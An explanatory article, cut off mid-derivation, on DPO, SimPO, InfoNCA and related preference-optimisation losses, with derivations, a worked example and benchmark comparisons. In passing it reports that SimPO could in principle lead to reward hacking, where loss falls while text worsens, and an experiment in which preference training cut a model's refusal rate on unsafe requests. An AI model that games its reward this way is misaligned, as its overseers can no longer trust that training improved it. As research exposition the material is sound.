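# Reference-free and multi-response preference optimisation, and the LLM-judge benchmarks used to compare the methods

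## What do preference optimisation and DPO do?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements, made by a person or another model, that one response to a prompt is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has become the standard method. Many later methods change one part of it. Researchers rank these methods mostly by their win rates on benchmarks where an LLM judge, itself a language model, picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer.

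### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really do come next in a very large body of text get a high probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

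$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one.

A pretrained language model needs further training to become a useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team at OpenAI therefore trained GPT-3 in further stages. In the first, contractors wrote example answers and the team trained the model to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human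 Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as the simplest way to adapt a language model to a task, and as standard practice.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't show it which answers are worse. To provide this information, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt. They trained a reward model on these rankings to predict a score for a response, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Comparing two answers is also often easier for people than writing an expert answer.

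The basic unit of such data is the preference pair, which is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). Multi-response data has more than two responses per prompt, each with a score. The labeller that chooses or scores the responses may be a person or a model.

Most of the methods compared here draw on one dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts from six public collections, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and it included several sizes of the same model family so that a writing style would not always go with good or bad answers. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues gave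 it all four responses to a prompt together to make its scoring more consistent.

UltraFeedback is therefore multi-response data, but DPO in its usual form needs pairs. A common recipe, from the open chat model Zephyr, keeps the highest-scoring response and one of the other three at random. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, object that this discards two responses per prompt and all the scores. Other experiments keep only the prompts. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, did this in two of their four main set-ups, sampling five new responses per prompt from the starting model and using a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst. The other two set-ups used the original UltraFeedback responses. Responses sampled from the model to be trained are called on-policy data, and responses from other models are called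 off-policy data.

### The objective and its optimum

DPO starts from the same objective as the reinforcement learning that it replaces. Suppose that a function $r(x,y)$ gives the quality of a response. Training should raise the average reward of the model's responses without letting the model drift far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

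The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

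This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

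The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with every probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was in the reference model. When $\beta$ is small, even modest differences in reward change the model a lot.

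The difficulty is the partition function $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. Nobody can compute it for a language model, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses throughout training and scoring them with the reward model, but this is also computationally demanding.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

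$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it. This expression still contains the partition function, which the next step removes.

That step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has an underlying reward and that the probability of a labeller choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

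$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the rewards counts, and since both responses answer the same prompt, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in each and cancels.

The last step replaces the unknown optimal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and chooses its parameters $\theta$ so as to make the labeller's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it yields the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

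$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

Here $i$ is either $w$ or $l$, and $\hat r_i = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the score that the objective assigns to response $i$ from the model's own probabilities. Training is a binary classification problem that requires no separate reward model and no sampling.

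The implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, so a response's reward rises as it becomes more probable than it was at the start, however improbable it is in absolute terms. The reference model is also all that is left of the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes as implicit in the loss. For each pair, a training step pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, which is smaller for pairs that the implicit rewards already order correctly by a wide margin and larger for pairs in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

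### A worked example

Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens, with a log-probability of −200 under the model in training and −210 under the reference model. The rejected response has 100 tokens, with log-probabilities of −90 and −95 respectively. $\beta$ is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

The chosen response has gained 10 units of log-probability since the start of training, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The rejected response has gained 5, so its implicit reward is 0.5. The difference is 0.5, which gives a preference probability of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and a loss of $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. The loss has fallen from about 0.69 before the first training step, when the two models were identical, both rewards were zero and the probability was 0.5.

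Both responses have become more probable, including the rejected one. The model still gives the rejected response a far higher probability than the chosen one (log-probabilities of −90 and −200), partly because it is shorter. The DPO loss doesn't penalise the model for either fact, because it depends only on how much more the chosen response's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's.

### Why chosen responses can become less likely

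The probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO training, along with that of rejected responses, although one would expect DPO to raise it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test prompts, so it is not confined to the training data.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose that further training in the example lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −200 to −215 and that of the rejected one from −90 to −110. The implicit rewards are now −0.5 and −1.5, so their difference grows to 1.0, the preference probability rises to 0.73, and the loss drops from 0.47 to 0.31. Yet the chosen response is about three million times less probable than before, and less probable than under the reference model.

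Some decline in likelihood follows from starting training at the SFT model. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn show that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This is zero at the start and negative once the two models differ. Because it is an average over all responses, the likelihood of the chosen ones need not fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, to a first approximation, a gradient step raises a single response's likelihood if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it otherwise.

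Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to pairs whose two responses are too similar. Both responses depend on the same model parameters, so when the model represents them similarly, making the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. The researchers showed this in a simple setting with one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

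Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain what the pair loses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the gain goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as the same word with different capitalisation. In an example of what they call catastrophic displacement, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

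It is less clear how much harm displacement does in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suspect that it matters most in mathematics and programming, where the chosen response is often the one correct answer. Training on such pairs with DPO lowered Mixtral-8×7B's average score on eight reasoning tests from 56.3 to 50.1. Their alternative loss, NCA, which constrains each response's implicit reward separately and keeps the chosen response's likelihood from falling, raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9. The two losses also differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues present the link between falling likelihood and lower scores as a hypothesis.

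### Two ways of changing DPO

The DPO loss uses a reference model and usually compares two responses, though Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for full rankings of several responses. Later methods change one or both of these features. SimPO (Meng and colleagues) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. InfoNCA (Chen and colleagues) keeps the reference model and learns from all the scored responses to a prompt at once. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of losses that use several responses and no reference model.

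| | Two responses | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | DPO | InfoNCA |
| **No reference model** | SimPO | REFA |

InfoNCA is a reference-based method, since its implicit reward is the same ratio to a reference model as DPO's. Gupta and colleagues also classify it as reference-based, though they discuss it under the same heading as SimPO, which is reference-free. They adapted it into REFA-InfoNCA, which does not use a reference model.

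## What changes when SimPO removes the reference model?

Meng and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the reference model in SimPO. DPO has to run this second model throughout training, which takes time and memory. DPO's implicit reward also differs from the quantity they think guides text generation, because a finished model generates text without a reference model.

### The reward, the target margin and the loss

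SimPO's implicit reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by $|y|$ normalises the reward for length. Without it, long responses would usually score lower than short ones. The constant $\beta$ no longer comes from a KL penalty and only sets the scale of the rewards. SimPO uses a larger $\beta$ than DPO because a per-token average is much smaller than a sum. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and used 2.0 or 2.5 in SimPO's four main set-ups.

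SimPO also adds a target margin $\gamma$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Maximum likelihood then gives the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)\big], \qquad r_i = \frac{\beta}{|y_i|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$.

In DPO, the preference probability is one half when the two responses have equal rewards, but in SimPO it is one half when the chosen response's reward is higher by $\gamma$. This constant works like the home advantage in statistical models of sports results, with the rejected response as the home team. It doesn't cap the difference in rewards, because the loss keeps falling beyond the margin, though more and more slowly.

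Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ gives the amount by which the chosen response's average token log-probability must exceed the rejected response's. This ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 in the four main set-ups, so the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities had to be about 1.1 to 2.2 times that of the rejected response.

### The worked example under SimPO

In the DPO example, the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200, and the rejected response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −90. The averages per token are −1.0 and −0.9. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values from one of the main set-ups, the SimPO rewards are −2.0 and −1.8. The chosen response's reward is 0.2 lower than the rejected response's, but the target is for it to be 1 higher, so the preference probability is $\sigma(-0.2 - 1) = \sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.23$ and the loss is about 1.46.

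DPO already orders this pair correctly, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, because the chosen response has gained more log-probability since the start of training. SimPO's reward does not depend on where the model started. Pairs like this one are common. When Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the model's implicit reward ordered correctly. DPO isn't trained to prevent this, since its loss doesn't contain the average, and it matters only if the average affects the quality of the answers that the model generates.

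The example can also be carried on to the later point in training at which both responses had become less probable:

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO reward difference | DPO loss | SimPO reward difference | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200, −90 | 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.2 | 1.46 |
| −215, −110 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.28 |

Like DPO's loss, SimPO's depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaPO* that SimPO lowers the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses in practice.

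### How the gradients differ

For one preference pair, the two losses have these gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, d\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, s\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

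The weight $d$ is $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, computed from DPO's implicit rewards, and $s$ is $\sigma(r_l - r_w + \gamma)$, computed from SimPO's. In the example, DPO gives the pair a fairly low weight of 0.38 because the chosen response has already gained more log-probability relative to the reference model than the rejected one. SimPO gives the pair a high weight of 0.77 because the rejected response still has the higher average log-probability per token.

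Length also affects the two gradients differently. DPO gives every token in the pair the same weight, so a 200-token response contributes twice as many terms as a 100-token one. Meng and colleagues argue that this can let long responses dominate DPO training. SimPO divides each response's sum by its length, so both responses carry the same total weight, and each token of the longer one carries half as much as each token of the shorter one.

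### Savings in time and memory

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU, because it doesn't run forward passes through a reference model to compute that model's probabilities. Meng and colleagues add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the implementation ran these passes separately from training, though this is not standard practice. The training responses are fixed and the reference model never changes, so a program can compute the probabilities once and store them. The passes still take time, so running them separately removes SimPO's memory advantage more completely than its time advantage.

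### Removing one component at a time

Meng and colleagues tested length normalisation and the target margin separately, using 7-billion-parameter Mistral models in two set-ups. Mistral-Base starts from a model that had only supervised fine-tuning and uses off-policy data. Mistral-Instruct starts from a publicly released chat model and uses on-policy data. They also added each component to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates (LC) on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. LC estimates how often an LLM judge would prefer the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's if both were equally long.

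| LC, % | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO scores well below DPO in both set-ups, and the models produce long, repetitive text. The worked example shows why. The total log-probability is −200 for the longer response and −90 for the shorter one, so to prefer the longer response, the model has to make up a gap of 110. It can do this by inflating the probabilities of long responses generally. By contrast, in pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, the model without normalisation gave the chosen responses a lower average log-probability than the rejected ones, so it had learned little from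 those pairs.

The same effect appears in held-out responses, in the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length. This correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. DPO falls in between because its reference model also assigns lower log-probabilities to longer responses, and subtracting these removes part of the effect of length.

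These correlations don't predict how long a model's own answers will be. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral-Base model trained with SimPO wrote answers about 26% longer than the one trained with DPO, even though SimPO had the lower correlation. Removing length normalisation lengthened SimPO's answers by about a quarter in Mistral-Base but shortened them by about 6% in Mistral-Instruct. LC still fell by 13 points in Mistral-Instruct, so verbosity cannot fully explain the fall.

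The effect of the margin, $\gamma$, depends on the set-up. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1.6 to zero reduced the win rate by 4.7 points in Mistral-Base, while lowering it from 0.3 to zero reduced the win rate by 1.2 points in Mistral-Instruct. The smaller loss is within the standard deviation of about 1.4 points that Meng and colleagues report for the win rate in that set-up. As they raised $\gamma$, the implicit reward ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also reduced the likelihood of the chosen responses. Gupta, Tang and colleagues also found that the win rate rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased, and that answers got longer.

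### Earlier losses without a reference model

SimPO was not the first loss to do without a reference model. Four earlier ones are RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO. Write $\ell$ for a response's log-probability, $\bar\ell$ for its average per token and $p = e^{\bar\ell}$ for the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In this notation the losses for one pair, as Meng and colleagues set them out, are:

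| Loss | Term comparing the responses | Supervised fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\; \bar\ell_l - \bar\ell_w)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\; \delta - \ell_w + \ell_l)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |
| CPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta\ell_w - \beta\ell_l)$ | $-\lambda\,\ell_w$ |
| ORPO | $-\lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$ | $-\bar\ell_w$ |
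| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w - \beta\bar\ell_l - \gamma)$ | none |

RRHF already compared average log-probabilities, but its comparison term is zero once the chosen response has the higher average. SLiC-HF uses total log-probabilities and has a margin, $\delta$. CPO also uses totals, but replaces the cut-off at zero with the logistic function, as in DPO.

ORPO compares odds, meaning the probability $p$ divided by $1-p$. *ORPO* (2024) argues that when supervised fine-tuning and preference learning are combined in a single stage, a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected responses too strongly, because the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text in the data. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that ORPO, like CPO, has no reference model and includes a fine-tuning term, but that ORPO also normalises for length.

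Nearly every element of SimPO therefore had a precedent. Gupta, Tang and colleagues credit ORPO with the average log-probability, but RRHF used it a year earlier. SimPO was new in combining an average log-probability, a logistic loss and a margin without the supervised fine-tuning term that the other four methods have.

That term keeps the chosen response probable, which gives some protection against degenerate solutions. Meng and colleagues put it back into SimPO when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. The model had scored 68.7% on GSM8K before preference training, so the term recovered most of what that training had lost.

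### Does the reward match generation?

Meng and colleagues say that average log-probability approximates the measure that guides generation. Beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps several candidate texts, uses it to rank them, and evaluators use it to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. To generate answers from their own models for AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used sampling, which draws one token at a time from the model's probabilities. For Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts, they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure ranks complete responses.

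With ordinary sampling, how often a model produces a given response depends on the response's total log-probability, not its average. Suppose training brings the pair in the worked example exactly to the target margin, with averages of −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.3 for the rejected one. The totals are then −160 and −130, so the model is still about ten trillion times more likely to produce the rejected response word for word, even though SimPO gives the chosen one a reward higher by the full margin.

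The average is still connected to generation, because a higher average means higher probabilities for the individual tokens, and the decoder chooses among those. But this connection is weaker than the match the argument depends on, and Meng and colleagues present the link between the mismatch and DPO's weaker performance as a hypothesis.

Meng and colleagues' experiments with length-normalised DPO help to test whether SimPO benefits from matching its reward to generation. This version of DPO still measures each response against the reference model, so its reward doesn't equal the average log-probability. In Mistral-Base it scored 21.0%, almost as much as SimPO's 21.5%, so length normalisation alone can account for nearly all of SimPO's LC advantage in that set-up. In Mistral-Instruct, normalisation lowered DPO's score to 21.7%, far below SimPO's 32.1%. Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast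 to the larger length differences between chosen and rejected responses in Mistral-Base, which leave normalisation more to correct. This explains why normalisation doesn't help DPO in Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowers its score or why SimPO does so much better. The match between SimPO's reward and generation might be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

### The reference model as a margin

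Removing the reference model changes the margin that each pair has to meet. DPO's reward difference can be rearranged as

$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \gamma_{\text{ref}}$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO thus has its own margin, which the reference model sets separately for each pair. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is why adding a fixed margin to DPO did not help. In the worked example, the reference log-probabilities are −210 and −95, so $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1 × (−115) = −11.5. DPO can therefore count the pair as correctly ordered even when the chosen response has a much lower total log-probability. Most of this allowance is due to the chosen response being longer.

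Length normalisation makes most of the allowance unnecessary. Gupta, Tang and colleagues show that putting a reference model into SimPO's loss is equivalent to replacing $\gamma$ with

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

In the example, the reference model's averages are −1.05 and −0.95, so the margin would be 0.8 with the reference model and 1.0 without it. At least for this pair, dropping the reference model from a length-normalised loss makes little difference.

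In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) measured the reference model's contribution while training a one-billion-parameter model with DPO. The log-ratio of the reference model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over each batch, stayed within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that on a fixed dataset the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin, which a constant could imitate. But a batch average can hide large differences between pairs, and they acknowledge that a reference model, unlike a fixed margin, can set different margins for easy and hard pairs.

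### Two theoretical readings of SimPO

DPO follows from a reinforcement learning objective, whereas Meng and colleagues motivated SimPO mainly by intuition and experiment. Çağatan and Akgün supply a derivation for part of it. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

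The steps are the same as for DPO. The optimal model is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, with no factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \alpha \log \pi^* + \alpha \log Z$, and the partition function again cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

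This is CPO's comparison term. To get SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün have to add length normalisation and the target margin, and they say that neither follows from the derivation. The theory therefore explains why a preference loss can omit the reference model, but not why SimPO works well. The ablation supports this, because SimPO without length normalisation, which is close to the derived loss, did worse than DPO.

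Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability, so its two terms in the DPO loss cancel. They justify this choice with a result from the CPO paper, which shows that if the reference model matched the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, the loss with a uniform reference would be an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. Real SFT models don't meet that condition, so the bound is a weak justification. Here too, length normalisation is a separate addition.

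The two readings are equivalent. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so penalising divergence from a uniform reference model is the same as adding an entropy bonus. If the reward were the same for every response, the optimum of DPO's objective would be the reference model, a working language model, whereas the optimum of the entropy objective would be a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, nearly all of which are meaningless. Training on a fixed set of pairs starts from a good model and stops long before it reaches that distribution, but nothing in the loss keeps the model close to where it started.

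### Stability without a KL penalty

Instead of a KL penalty, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, preference data from many domains and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on chosen responses and found it reasonably small. Gupta, Tang and colleagues also report little divergence after SimPO training of Mistral and Llama 3 chat models. Meng and colleagues still warn that, in principle, SimPO could lead to reward hacking, where the model's loss is low but its text gets worse.

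The learning rate turned out to matter a great deal for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After users complained that the released SimPO model had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 LC, % | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

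MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the GSM8K scores here come from a different testing procedure than those above. The model with the highest win rate lost 21 points in mathematics, while training at the lower learning rates left its other abilities almost intact. Gemma-2-9B showed no comparable loss at any of the three learning rates tried, so the risk also depends on the starting model. Keeping a reference model does not always prevent such losses. In an earlier comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO.

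Çağatan and Akgün found a clearer difference between the methods when they trained a weaker model, Pythia-1B, to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work well for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin they tried. The likelihood of the responses collapsed, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO trained well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

They also tested the entropy objective in online training, where the model keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. SimPO learns from fixed pairs instead, but the test shows how an entropy bonus behaves in place of a KL penalty. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable with the KL penalty, but the entropy bonus led to over-optimisation whatever its size. At 10⁻⁷, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, though the smaller one did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter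 model never improved on its SFT model, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts away from the reference model, and so pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows as the model's responses become less probable, which can encourage further drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilised the smallest model at 10⁻⁶, as expected under this explanation, but didn't stabilise the 2.8-billion-parameter model. All the experiments used the same summarisation task and each configuration ran only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may be partly chance. The experiments are still a good reason not to assume that SimPO's stability on fixed data would carry over to online training.

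### Changing the reward's shape or the margin

Later variants of SimPO try to control its training without bringing back the reference model. AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward:

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\Big)$$

AlphaPO's reward becomes SimPO's as $\alpha$ approaches zero. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the entropy coefficient.) Gupta, Tang and colleagues trace likelihood displacement partly to the logarithm, which is steeper at low probabilities. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 differ by 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, but probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 differ by 0.69. Lowering both probabilities can therefore increase the reward difference even when the gap between them stays the same. In their experiments, values of $\alpha$ far from zero reduced the displacement, but a slightly positive value gave the best win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct,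 LC rose from 42.1% with SimPO to 45.4% with AlphaPO. Some displacement thus seems compatible with good results on this benchmark.

LMPO, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one computed for each pair from the model in training. The margin is larger when the chosen response has a low normalised probability and little or no lead over the rejected one. This restores some of the variation between pairs that the reference model provided in DPO. LMPO's length-controlled win rate was within 0.3 points of SimPO's in three of four set-ups. In the fourth, Mistral-Base, LMPO reached 20.9%, against 17.7% for a SimPO model that Li and colleagues had retrained. Meng and colleagues' original SimPO model had scored 21.5% there, so the gap between the two SimPO runs is larger than LMPO's gain.

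## How does InfoNCA learn from several scored responses?

UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, but researchers usually run DPO on only two of them and drop the scores. Chen and colleagues, who use one GPT-4 score from 0 to 10 per response, give examples from the dataset. In one pair, both responses give the same answer, and they score 8.0 and 7.5. In another, the first response solves an equation and scores 9.0, while the second declines and scores 4.0. DPO treats the two pairs alike. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes a preference pair as a target that gives the chosen response probability 1 and the rejected one 0. Such a target cannot express how much better the chosen response is.

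InfoNCA replaces it with a target that covers all the responses and depends on their scores.

### Deriving InfoNCA

The derivation starts from DPO's optimal model, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha} / Z(x)$. Chen and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the strength of the KL penalty, which was $\beta$ in DPO's derivation, and keep $\beta$ for the scale of the implicit reward. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to AlphaPO's and to the entropy coefficient.)

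They then adapt noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that trains a model to tell real data from noise. Imagine $K$ responses to one prompt. One of them comes from $\pi^*$ and the other $K-1$ come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in random order. If response $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$, the probability of the whole set is

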